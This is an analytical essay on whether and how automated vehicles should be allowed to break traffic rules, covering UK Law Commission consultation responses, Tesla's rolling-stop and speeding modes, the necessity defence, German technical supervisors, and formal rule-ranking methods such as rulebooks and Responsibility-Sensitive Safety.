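In Question 41 of a consultation that closed in February 2019, Britain's two Law Commissions asked whether an automated driving system should ever be permitted to exceed the speed limit "within current accepted tolerances". Of the 123 respondents who addressed it, about 60 said never, and a similar number thought that exceeding the limit might sometimes be necessary. No respondent wanted automated vehicles to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.

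The tolerance comes from police guidelines, which suggest acting against drivers who exceed the limit by more than 10 percent plus 2 mph. In a 30 mph zone, that threshold is 35 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 35 mph carries about 36 percent more than one at 30 mph ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36).

If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one at 30 mph and the other at 35, the faster car will still be going about 18 mph (√(35² − 30²)) where the slower one stops. This calculation leaves out reaction time, during which the faster car also travels farther.

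| Speed limit | Limit plus 10% plus 2 mph | Extra kinetic energy | Speed left where a car at the limit would have stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 mph | 24 mph | 44% | 13 mph |
| 30 mph | 35 mph | 36% | 18 mph |
| 50 mph | 57 mph | 30% | 27 mph |
| 70 mph | 79 mph | 27% | 37 mph |

The extra 2 mph is a larger share of a low limit, so the formula is proportionally most generous on streets where people are likely to be walking. This is no great problem for a police force that wants to avoid disputes over the accuracy of its equipment, but the formula would be an odd way to set a target speed for a fleet of cars.

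The RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 people for its response to the consultation. They were much more supportive than the consultation's respondents of letting automated vehicles exceed the speed limit within the tolerance. Of those polled, 68 percent supported it to maintain traffic flow, 75 percent to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit, and 85 percent in the interests of safety, such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision.

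These majorities are less informative than they look. Each question assumed that speeding would achieve the stated benefit, but much of the experts' disagreement was about whether it would. The panel also consisted of motorists, who save time by speeding, while some of the added danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists. The sharp-braking case is particularly weak for a machine, because a car with data on where the lower limit begins can start to slow down earlier, as one respondent expected automated vehicles to do.

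The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a British charity, made the fullest objection. It argued that the police guidelines reflect the limited accuracy of enforcement equipment and a policy of concentrating on serious offences, and that it is a mistake to read them as permission. PACTS also thought machines should not be allowed to do what the law forbids people to do. It would accept only small, brief breaches of the speed limit, for example when the gradient changes, which is roughly what the commuter's cruise control needed.

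Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, predicted that any tolerance "will effectively become the new limit", as manufacturers compete to make their products attractive. A tolerance is meant to absorb error, as when a person who aims for 30 mph drifts up to 33. Software that aims for 35 has used all of the tolerance before any error occurs, so its first downhill stretch takes it over the threshold, and its makers then have a reason to ask for a further margin.

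The best argument on the other side concerns differences in speed. Transport Canada, the Canadian government's transport department, told the Commissions that such differences can be a significant factor in collisions, so that a small allowance of 5 to 10 km/h might be reasonable in mixed traffic. Zurich Insurance made a similar point and cited better safety on Scotland's A9 road after lorries were allowed to do 50 mph instead of 40. One road is thin evidence, and in any case the A9 is an example of rule revision, because the lorries were obeying a new limit. If 35 mph is the right speed for a street, the government can put 35 on the sign, where everybody can see it and object. (Setting limits from the speeds that drivers already choose has problems of its own.)

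Some of these problems are best fixed by improving the rule. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre suggested phasing in lower speed limits through marked transition zones, which would also spare human drivers from braking sharply.

### Whether obeying the rules causes crashes

Defenders of programmed violations often say that a strictly lawful car is a hazard, because drivers behind it do not expect it to stop or slow down. The usual evidence is a 2021 analysis by Goodall, which Reed and colleagues cite. Goodall found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as human-driven ones in a study that recorded people's everyday driving. He suggested that the way automated vehicles stopped, or stayed stopped, at intersections probably contributed.

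That is a large difference, but it is weak evidence about strict compliance, because the overall ratio doesn't separate collisions in which the car was hesitating from those in which it was obeying a rule that most people ignore. No traffic law requires a car to stay at an empty junction after its turn has come. If such hesitation caused most of the collisions, engineers could fix the problem by making the car move off promptly, without changing any rule. Only collisions in which the car was obeying a commonly ignored rule would count against the law.

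Severity matters as well. A low-speed rear-end collision often only dents a bumper, but a car that rolls through a stop sign may hit a cyclist. Preventing ten dented bumpers would not justify putting one more cyclist in hospital. A fleet that drives mostly on busy city streets also meets more junctions per mile than the average motorist, which would raise its rate of rear-end collisions even if it drove normally.

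The figure also describes vehicles on the road in 2021 or earlier, and the software has changed a great deal since. Austin's low crash count for early 2026 does not suggest that automated cars are often hit from behind there, although a count without mileage cannot show whether their rate is high or low. The complaints behind the 2025 inquiry into Tesla concerned cars that broke traffic rules, so strict compliance does not explain them. The evidence that strict compliance causes crashes is therefore weak. Showing that it does so in current cars would require data on rear-end collisions per mile for each software version, with lawful stops counted separately from needless ones.

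A related worry is that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way. Charles Fox, who studies encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles using game theory, told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a vehicle must be able to make a "credible threat" to hit people, or to impose some other cost on them, if it is to make any progress. The reasoning is easy to write down. Suppose that a pedestrian gains *g* by stepping out in front of the car, suffers harm *H* if it hits them, and expects this to happen with probability *p*. Stepping out pays whenever

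*g* > *p* × *H*

and if *p* is zero, it always pays. Fox concluded that there must be some small probability of carrying out the threat in the program.

The inequality requires only a tiny *p* to deter people, because being hit by a car is vastly worse than waiting a few seconds. If the harm is a million times the gain, one chance in a million will do. A risk of about that size may well exist already without anybody programming it, since no detection system is perfect and pedestrians know that brakes have limits. A threat also works only on people who can perceive it and get out of the way. Other respondents worried about blind people and wheelchair users, and around 60 of the 125 who engaged with the question were strongly against a car ever "edging through" pedestrians. Fox's "other cost" is more promising. For example, Apollo Vehicle Safety suggested increasingly strident alerts or, to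 provoke debate, spraying water ahead of the car.

### Assertive modes

Carmakers are acting before this debate is settled. A 2022 recall removed the rolling stop from Tesla's "Assertive" mode, but Tesla later released the faster "Mad Max" mode. In James Reason's terms, selling such a mode comes close to selling an optimising violation, because the software drives fast to satisfy the owner's taste for speed.

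Even people who favoured a tolerance in 2019 did not want users to be able to select a speeding mode. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, could accept a car that speeded up to complete a safe overtake, but not one that exceeded the limit at the user's request. A selectable mode could also easily start the competition that Transport Systems Catapult predicted, because buyers notice a quicker journey more readily than a slightly higher risk to strangers.

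Tesla's record looks more like slipping standards than the discovery of a bad rule. The 2020 rolling stop at least came with a list of conditions. If the reports about Mad Max are right, cars were again failing to stop at stop signs less than four years after the recall, though no state had decided in the meantime that drivers may skip them. Tesla could answer this by publishing how its cars behave in each mode at stop signs with clear and obstructed views.

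NHTSA's position that the human driver remains fully responsible makes sense for watching the road, since the software requires supervision. But a driver who picks a mode from a menu does not set its speeds or decide how it handles stop signs, and can probably find out only by using it. NHTSA can act against the company through its power over defects, but that process is slow, and the rolling stop was available for fifteen months before the recall. Requiring manufacturers to declare in advance every traffic rule that a mode will break, and by how much, would let the regulator object before any car breaks those rules.

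## Breaking a rule to avoid harm

Obeying a traffic rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it. Suppose a child runs into the road, the car cannot stop in time, and the only free space is across a double yellow line. Almost nobody thinks the driver should stay in the lane and hit the child.

A driver who crosses a solid yellow line to avoid harm needs permission to break the rule this once, or a defence afterwards. The case does not show that the rule is wrong, because crossing the line is dangerous on nearly every other occasion. The argument for revising the rule is stronger when a situation recurs, because somebody could then describe in advance where the rule will give the wrong result. If delivery vans block the same lane beside a solid line every morning, the council can repaint the line.

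This distinction is slightly less clear for large fleets, because an emergency that a motorist meets once in a lifetime might happen to a big robotaxi company every week. But if nobody can predict where it will happen or what the car will have to do, nobody can write a better rule for it. Unlike a startled human driver, though, the company has time to plan its response.

### The necessity defence

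Courts already deal with emergencies through the necessity defence. A defendant who uses it admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Texas has put the defence in its criminal code, while in some other states judges developed it case by case. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the version in Florida's standard jury instructions, which has six conditions:

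1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or to somebody else.
3. The harm was real and imminent.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
6. The harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

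These conditions exclude most habitual violations. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction prevents no harm, and one that speeds to keep up with traffic is not usually avoiding imminent danger.

In *People v. Morris* (1987), a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), by contrast, the court said that prudently leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence at all, because Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane only "as nearly as practical". Under that reading, a carmaker whose car swerves around a branch does not have to rely on necessity, which would mean admitting a breach and persuading a judge or jury that it was justified.

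### Programming the law as it stands

D'Amato and colleagues argue that this body of law is already complete enough for machines. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The traffic code is only one part of the law of driving, which also includes a duty of care to other road users, the necessity defence and the decisions of appeal courts.
2. Legislators and judges have refined this law over time, so it expresses what society considers ethical driving. It works as a social contract between road users.
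3. Taken as a whole, the law already ranks care for people above the specific rules of the traffic code.
4. A developer who programs that ranking into a car therefore meets both its legal and its ethical duties, and needs no new law.

They turn the ranking into three ordered rules. The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Subject to that, it must avoid harm, even by breaking the traffic code. It may break the code only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and the car predicts that obeying the code would cause greater harm. Otherwise, it must follow the code.

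The car obeys explicit rules in the code exactly, but where a rule requires judgement, with a phrase such as "when safe to do so", it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. For example, if the code lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it.

The rules also limit how long a car can break the code in an emergency. Before breaking it, the car has to predict that by the end of the manoeuvre it will be driving lawfully again or will have reached a safe state. A car's software generally plans its path about ten seconds ahead, so an emergency swerve cannot turn into a long drive on the wrong side of the road.

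Outside emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues want full compliance, partly because there is no clear legal defence for routine speeding. They also argue that laws would be more effective if machines followed them. If a council lowers a speed limit from 30 to 25 mph, some human drivers will ignore the new sign, but every car programmed to comply will slow down. A developer who thinks a rule hinders traffic without improving safety should raise this with the regulator, which gives the public a say.

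This answers the objection about authority raised against Tesla's rolling stop, but D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. Human drivers ignore a speed limit that is set too low, while a compliant fleet would obey it until somebody changed the sign. The approach therefore depends on regulators responding fairly quickly, which they may not do, as Aurora's long wait for a waiver from the warning-triangle rule showed.

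One of their examples shows the main difficulty with the ordering. A pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a two-lane road, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line, passes the pedestrian and returns. If swerving would bring the car too close to an oncoming road user, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

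D'Amato and colleagues define the duty of care as a minimum acceptable distance, so a car can breach it by coming too close to somebody without touching them. Under these rules, a car might hit a pedestrian to avoid a near miss with an oncoming driver. D'Amato and colleagues also count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the car may not scrape a van to save the pedestrian's life.

They reply that a car facing one crash should not draw new people into it. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to produce a better overall result. They add that a system that compared injuries would have to predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead, which no car could do accurately. They warn developers against setting the minimum distance too high, because that would rule out useful swerves.

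The reply is convincing when the swerve risks a head-on crash, but less so when the oncoming driver has plenty of time to brake. The strict duty is also their own interpretation of the law. Florida's sixth condition requires weighing the harm avoided against the harm caused, so a jury there might excuse a swerve that the strict duty forbids. If existing law allows more than one way of programming the car, somebody still has to choose between them.

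### A goal function set by legislators

Reed and colleagues think that legislators should make this choice. Traffic law relies on human judgement, through phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and they argue that machines lack this judgement. A separate traffic code for machines would not solve the problem, because nobody can list every situation a car might meet.

Reed and colleagues argue that training the car on examples of driving would not work either. Crashes are rare in the data, and a system that learns from examples does not learn the reasons for the behaviour. If lawmakers do nothing, manufacturers will settle the hard cases themselves, each in its own way. Reed and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should enact an "ethical goal function" after a public debate.

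A goal function gives each possible action a score based on its likely effects, and the car takes the action with the highest score. A very simple one might be

score = −(chance of injury × weight of an injury) − (minutes of delay × weight of a minute)

Suppose the legislature decides that one injury counts as much as a million minutes of delay. Mounting the kerb to spare 30 people a two-minute delay would save 60 minutes in total, so it would be worth doing only if it raised the chance of an injury by less than 60 in a million.

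Reed and colleagues propose a richer approach that would also take account of how an event unfolds and who is affected. They would test it in simulation, revise it with experience and let countries adopt different versions. They want safety to come before comfort and travel time, and report that everyone in the audience at a 2021 conference agreed in an online poll. That order is easy to agree on, but a legislature would also have to agree on the weights.

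It is also unclear when the function should apply. If it applies only in emergencies, somebody has to define an emergency in advance, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem because emergencies are by definition unexpected. If it applies all the time, every traffic rule could become one factor in a sum, and the car might drive through a red light whenever the sum favoured it. A pedestrian who relies on the red light cannot see that calculation, yet Reed and colleagues stress that other road users must be able to predict what a car will do.

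A defender could reply that the traffic code would still set limits in ordinary driving. The systems that Reed and colleagues describe already combine learned behaviour with explicit rules that keep it within legal bounds. Their proposal also has an advantage over a manufacturer's private rules, because elected representatives would be responsible for it. However, it does little to reduce the risk of error. In an emergency the car would have to estimate the chance of an injury within a fraction of a second, and a bad estimate would make the score unreliable no matter who set the weights.

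FiveAI, a developer of self-driving software, suggested to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a digital highway code could set a maximum risk of harming a pedestrian and let developers decide how to calculate and control it. Such a performance requirement looks easier to legislate than a full goal function, because lawmakers would have to agree on a maximum risk but not on how many minutes of delay an injury is worth.

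### Terms that resist coding

Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, examined in 2017 how automated vehicles could comply with Dutch traffic law. According to D'Amato and colleagues, he argued that traffic law and ethics embody the same values, safety and efficiency, so their requirements almost completely coincide. Where a specific rule would give a bad result, the wider law usually permits an exception. For example, courts accept that a driver may run a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Dutch law also has a general ban on endangering or obstructing traffic, which overrides specific rules that conflict with it.

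Up to this point, Prakken largely agrees with D'Amato and colleagues, but he is less optimistic about turning the law into software. Engineers can program a car to rank the rules by priority, but the general provisions depend on open terms such as "danger" and "reasonable", and a car cannot use a ranking to determine whether a situation is dangerous. Past court decisions are too varied to yield a formula. Prakken therefore suggests that industry standards could define these terms more precisely.

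The two halves of this position are in tension. Law and ethics coincide largely because the law contains open-ended exceptions, which are hardest for a machine to apply. For example, a car that followed only the easily coded rules would stop at the red light even with the injured passenger inside.

A car arguably does not need the full meaning of an open-ended legal term, only a policy that stays on the safe side of it. In the Netherlands, for example, a yellow light means stop unless the car is too close to reasonably do so, and an engineer can turn that into a threshold for braking. But caution can also break the law. Google once capped its cars at 25 mph for safety, and California police stopped one that was holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone.

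Prakken also doubts that developers need to spend much time on dilemmas in which the car must choose whom to hit. Dutch courts rarely see such cases, and mostly ask whether the driver should have anticipated the danger. This is useful advice for engineers because a car passing a row of parked vehicles at 20 mph needs less than half the braking distance it would need at 30, so it will less often have to break a traffic rule to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

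### Mounting the kerb

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether a highly automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement. Of the 124 respondents who addressed the question, 70 (56 percent) expressly supported allowing this to let an emergency vehicle pass, 64 (52 percent) to avoid a collision and 46 (37 percent) to keep traffic flowing. These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because the respondents were mostly interested organisations and individuals who chose to reply. A complete ban would be impractical because cars must cross pavements to reach driveways and some side roads.

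British law already has an exception for emergencies. Reed and colleagues cite section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which makes it an offence to drive on a footpath without lawful authority, but a court may not convict a driver who proves they did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. There is very little case law on how far this exception extends.

Supporters of letting automated cars swerve onto the pavement to avoid a collision mostly argued that machines should have the same options as human drivers. Opponents doubted that this option would be much use. Transport Systems Catapult expected that swerving onto the pavement would be the best response only extremely rarely where the speed limit is 30 mph. It also warned that people could emerge from buildings or gardens outside the sensors' field of view. One respondent added that hitting the kerb could burst a tyre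 and make the car lose control.

PACTS thought a car was unlikely to assess the road and the pavement quickly or accurately enough. Faster computers may have weakened that objection since 2019, but they do not help a car detect what is behind a hedge.

D'Amato and colleagues propose rules that handle this case well. The car may mount the kerb if braking will not prevent the collision and the pavement is visibly clear. They note that if the car moves into an area it cannot see, a court could treat this as negligence instead of necessity, because nobody could reasonably have judged the harm it might cause. The existing emergency exception probably covers the first situation, so lawmakers have little reason to revise the rule. Transport for West Midlands suggested that manufacturers might have to report every such manoeuvre for independent investigation, which would be sensible because these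 should be rare.

The same rules give an awkward result when a car can let an ambulance pass only by mounting the pavement. No collision is imminent, so the car may not break an explicit rule, and the ambulance has to wait behind it. D'Amato and colleagues would have the developer raise the problem with regulators. A change to the rules seems justified because the situation recurs and lawmakers can describe it in advance: an emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren on, the car has no other way to clear the lane, and the pavement beside it is empty.

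In its response, the Confederation of Passenger Transport proposed a speed limit for such an exception of about 5 km/h, or walking pace. Brake, a road-safety charity, opposes any sudden move onto the pavement but accepted that vehicles could move onto it slowly to let emergency vehicles pass, if developers first showed that this was safe.

In a Disability Equality Scotland poll, 80 percent of respondents (28 people) said automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. One of them pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know an emergency vehicle was nearby. The exception should therefore require the car to wait for anyone on the pavement, and never rely on them to move.

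Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the exception should cover human drivers. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted the same rules to apply whoever is in control. But Reed and colleagues note that the Highway Code tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb to make way for emergency vehicles. An exception for machines alone would need evidence that they check the pavement more reliably than people do. It could also be temporary, since the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders expected radio warnings between vehicles to let cars clear the way long before an ambulance arrives.

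Mounting the kerb to keep traffic moving does not usually prevent an injury, so the necessity defence does not apply. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, warned that automated vehicles could cause gridlock unless the Highway Code let all drivers mount the kerb for this reason. Wayve, which develops self-driving software, replied in effect that traffic flow is unrelated to public safety.

On a street too narrow for two cars to pass, the conflict arises in the same place every day, so the council can deal with it by marking a passing place or making the street one-way. This would also help human drivers, and no car would have to judge whether the pavement was clear.

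Several respondents, including the Automobile Association and the Crown Prosecution Service, proposed avoiding much of this problem by having the car hand control to a person inside it, at least in situations involving emergency vehicles or traffic flow. The Metropolitan Police wanted the vehicle always to obey the law, so that only that person could decide to break it. This keeps responsibility clear, but a handover takes time, and a driverless taxi has nobody to take over. Transport Systems Catapult expected that by the time cars could do without such a person, other solutions would prevent most of these situations. That now looks optimistic, since robotaxis in the United States have blocked fire engines and ambulances.

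### A person who releases the manoeuvre

German law keeps a human involved in decisions about breaking traffic rules, even when a car has no driver. The Road Traffic Act permits vehicles with an "autonomous driving function" to operate without a driver in approved areas. If such a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition". It then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor and sends the data needed to assess the manoeuvre.

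The Act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can approve driving manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle. In 2021, a committee of the German parliament drafted the definition of the minimal-risk condition, in which the car stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, with appropriate regard for the traffic around it.

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. The car stops, switches on its hazard lights and proposes crossing the line. The supervisor looks at the data and, if the manoeuvre seems safe, approves it. The rule about solid lines stays the same, and a human is responsible for the decision to depart from it.

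This procedure works best for obstructions where waiting is merely inconvenient, as on the narrow street, although a stationary car can itself become an obstruction. It does not help in an emergency where a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of the car, because nobody could assess a proposal in that time. It could even make the ambulance case worse if the car stops in the lane with its hazard lights on and the supervisor is slow to respond.

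In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom asks for a more practical interpretation of the duty to remove a car from the road without delay once it is in the minimal-risk condition. It wants this interpretation to be consistent with the rules for conventional vehicles.

The supervisors' decisions could also help lawmakers find rules that need revision. If supervisors approve the same manoeuvre across the same solid line 200 times in a year without a near miss, the road authority has good reason to review the line. A single approval in an unusual emergency would not justify a review.

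## How a machine decides which rule gives way

A German technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule, but the car has to find the manoeuvre first. Its planning software, or planner, compares many possible trajectories for the next few seconds and picks one. To take traffic rules into account, the planner needs each rule in a form that it can compute. When every trajectory breaks some rule, it also needs a way to decide which rule to break.

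### Writing a rule as a formula

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates part of the German traffic code into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. The language has operators such as "always", "next" and "until", as well as "and", "not" and "implies".

They first split a rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They add each exception to the premise in negated form, so that the rule applies only when no exception does. Then they break both halves into conditions that software can check. For example, German drivers may not speed up while another car is overtaking them. For a car *i* and another car *j*, the formula is

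□ ( right(*i*, *j*) ∧ near(*i*, *j*) → ¬ accelerating(*i*) )

This means that at every moment, if car *i* is to the right of car *j* and near it, car *i* is not accelerating.

The formula depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. Esterle and colleagues set "near" at 3 metres and ignored any acceleration below 0.5 m/s². The ban on passing on the right has an exception for dense traffic. They found no official figure for dense traffic that a car could use, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The code also requires a "substantially higher speed" for overtaking. They took this to mean 10 km/h faster, a figure that German courts had set for trucks.

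Translating the code can also expose gaps in it. On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let cars in one at a time. The code does not make the second rule an exception to the first. Esterle and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify this.

In the recordings of human drivers used to check the formulas, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind, and drivers in the German recording were too close to the car ahead about 8 percent of the time. The recordings came from busy merges, where drivers have to squeeze in, so the rates are probably lower on ordinary roads. Still, a planner that rejected every trajectory that broke a formula might often have none left.

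### Scoring a violation

A true-or-false formula does not help a planner choose between two unlawful trajectories. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a rule as a function that scores every trajectory by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. They developed the approach at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

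Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h as one example. The score can be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. A car that does 50 km/h for four seconds scores 4 × 5 = 20, and one that does 65 km/h for two seconds scores 2 × 20 = 40. If the score counted only seconds, the faster car would look better. For hitting a person, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

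Engineers can also use signal temporal logic, a related formal language, to measure how badly a rule is violated. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this language with a strict ranking of rules.

### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of scored rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest rule first. If their scores differ, it picks the trajectory with the lower score, regardless of how the two compare on lower-priority rules. If they tie, it moves to the next rule. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

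The ranking of the rules can also be incomplete. Trajectory *x* then counts as at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Some pairs of trajectories cannot be ranked against each other, which leaves the choice to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

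Rulebooks build on earlier work on least-violation planning and offer one way to define which violation is the least. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) sets the task of satisfying as many high-priority requirements as possible, whereas a conventional planner reports failure if it cannot meet them all. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a trial of this idea on a self-driving golf cart. The cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, even though the road curved and cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

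Another way to decide is to use a weighted sum of the scores, like the goal function that Reed and colleagues want legislators to enact. Enough small benefits can then outweigh a serious violation, which a strict ranking never allows. The two methods can also be combined. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes rules that have both a priority level and a weight, and Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums among rules of equal rank.

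Strict ranking has the opposite weakness, because even a tiny difference on a high rule overrides every rule below it. If the score for clearance kept improving with distance, the car would swing far too wide to gain another centimetre. Censi and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the shortfall below a minimum distance. Every trajectory that leaves enough room scores zero, so the choice among them depends on the lower rules.

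In one of their experiments, the order of the rules determined which vehicle the car hit. They made two vehicles suddenly appear to a planner, 12 metres ahead and moving towards the car, one of them in its own lane. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop (9.5² / (2 × 3.5)) and a crash was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking protects the company from blame but makes the impact harder. That ranking may still be defensible, and D'Amato and colleagues make a similar choice by putting the duty of care first among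 their three rules, but it is hardly a choice for a software team to make alone.

### A formula for safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. They wanted a proof of safety because road testing is too slow. They estimated that showing that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, all of which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

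The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The first is not to hit anyone from behind, which requires a following distance of at least

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as *B*. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and may meanwhile accelerate at up to *a*, before braking at a rate of at least *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

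If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because overly cautious values make cars block traffic and less cautious ones weaken the guarantee. The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than *B*.

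The mathematics of RSS is sound within its assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, built with theorem-proving software, that cars obeying the model's rules for following distance do not collide. But RSS leaves out most of the traffic code. Of the nine rules that Esterle and colleagues list for German dual carriageways, it covers only safe distance and right of way. D'Amato and colleagues point out that RSS does not address cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the RSS rules are not in logical form, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically.

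A car could use RSS to work out whether an oncoming vehicle is far enough away, but not whether it may cross a solid line to get past an obstacle. The RSS distance is probably most useful as one score in a rulebook, alongside scores for the rest of the traffic code.

### A parked van and a solid line

Suppose a delivery van has parked in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line. The car cannot pass without crossing the line, and the oncoming lane is empty. It can wait, cross with ample clearance, or cross while passing too close to the van. If the minimum clearance is 1 metre, the scores might look like this:

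| Option | Clearance: shortfall | Line: time across it | Progress: time standing still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | As long as the van stays |
| Cross with ample clearance | 0 | 6 seconds | 0 |
| Cross with too little clearance | 0.6 metres | 4 seconds | 0 |

With clearance at the top of the ranking, the close pass loses at once. The other two options tie on clearance, so the next rule decides. If that is the line, the car waits, whether the van stays for ten seconds or ten hours. If it is progress, the car crosses, even if the van is about to drive off. (If progress came first, the line second and clearance last, the close pass would win, because it spends less time across the line.)

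When engineers choose whether the line or progress ranks higher, they are deciding a legal question, namely whether a blocked lane justifies crossing a solid line. If the line ranks higher, the car never crosses it to pass a blockage, whereas a car that ranks progress higher obeys the line only when doing so causes no delay. If progress included time lost behind slow vehicles, that second car would also cross a solid line to overtake a tractor.

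Censi and colleagues tested a similar case with a planner for a Renault Zoe, although their car had just enough room to pass the obstacle without leaving its lane. They gave top priority to not getting stuck behind the obstacle, so waiting was never the best option. The car crossed the lane boundary and left plenty of room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the order was reversed.

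Many human drivers would go round the van. Prakken (2017), in *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, gives almost this case as an example of conduct that is illegal but socially acceptable, as long as nothing is coming the other way. He concludes that traffic law should guide an automated vehicle but not fully govern it, because social conventions and common sense sometimes override a legal rule. That fairly describes how people drive, but a company has no more authority to program such an override than Tesla had to program the rolling stop.

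A weighted sum would give a compromise that seems sensible. If one second across the line counted as much as ten seconds of waiting, the car would cross once it expected to wait more than a minute. However, the car would have to guess when the van's driver will return. The weights also interact. The close pass saves two seconds across the line, equivalent to 20 seconds of waiting, so the car would choose it if a metre of missing clearance counted for less than about 33 seconds of waiting. An inspector would have to check every such trade-off.

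A conditional exception avoids both of the bad results. Using the method of Esterle and colleagues, lawmakers could put it in the premise of the rule:

□ ( solid line ∧ ¬ (parked vehicle blocks the lane ∧ oncoming lane is clear) → ¬ crossing )

In words, the rule with its exception is "At every moment, if there is a solid line, then the car is not crossing it, unless a parked vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear." The solid-line rule can now stay above progress in the ranking. When both conditions hold, crossing with ample clearance and waiting both score zero on the solid-line rule, and crossing scores better on progress, so the automated car crosses. When a car is coming, the exception does not apply and the automated car waits. It also stays behind the tractor, because the tractor is not parked.

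Somebody would have to define these conditions carefully. If the car passes the van at 5 m/s and spends six seconds across the line, it travels 30 metres. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in that time, so the automated car would need to see at least 110 metres of empty road. On a bend with less visibility, it would have to wait. It must also distinguish a parked van from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, or it will pull out to overtake the queue.

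Traffic law already has exceptions of this kind. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which US states base their traffic codes, forbids stopping in an intersection except "when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic". D'Amato and colleagues note that a rulebook can easily implement such exceptions.

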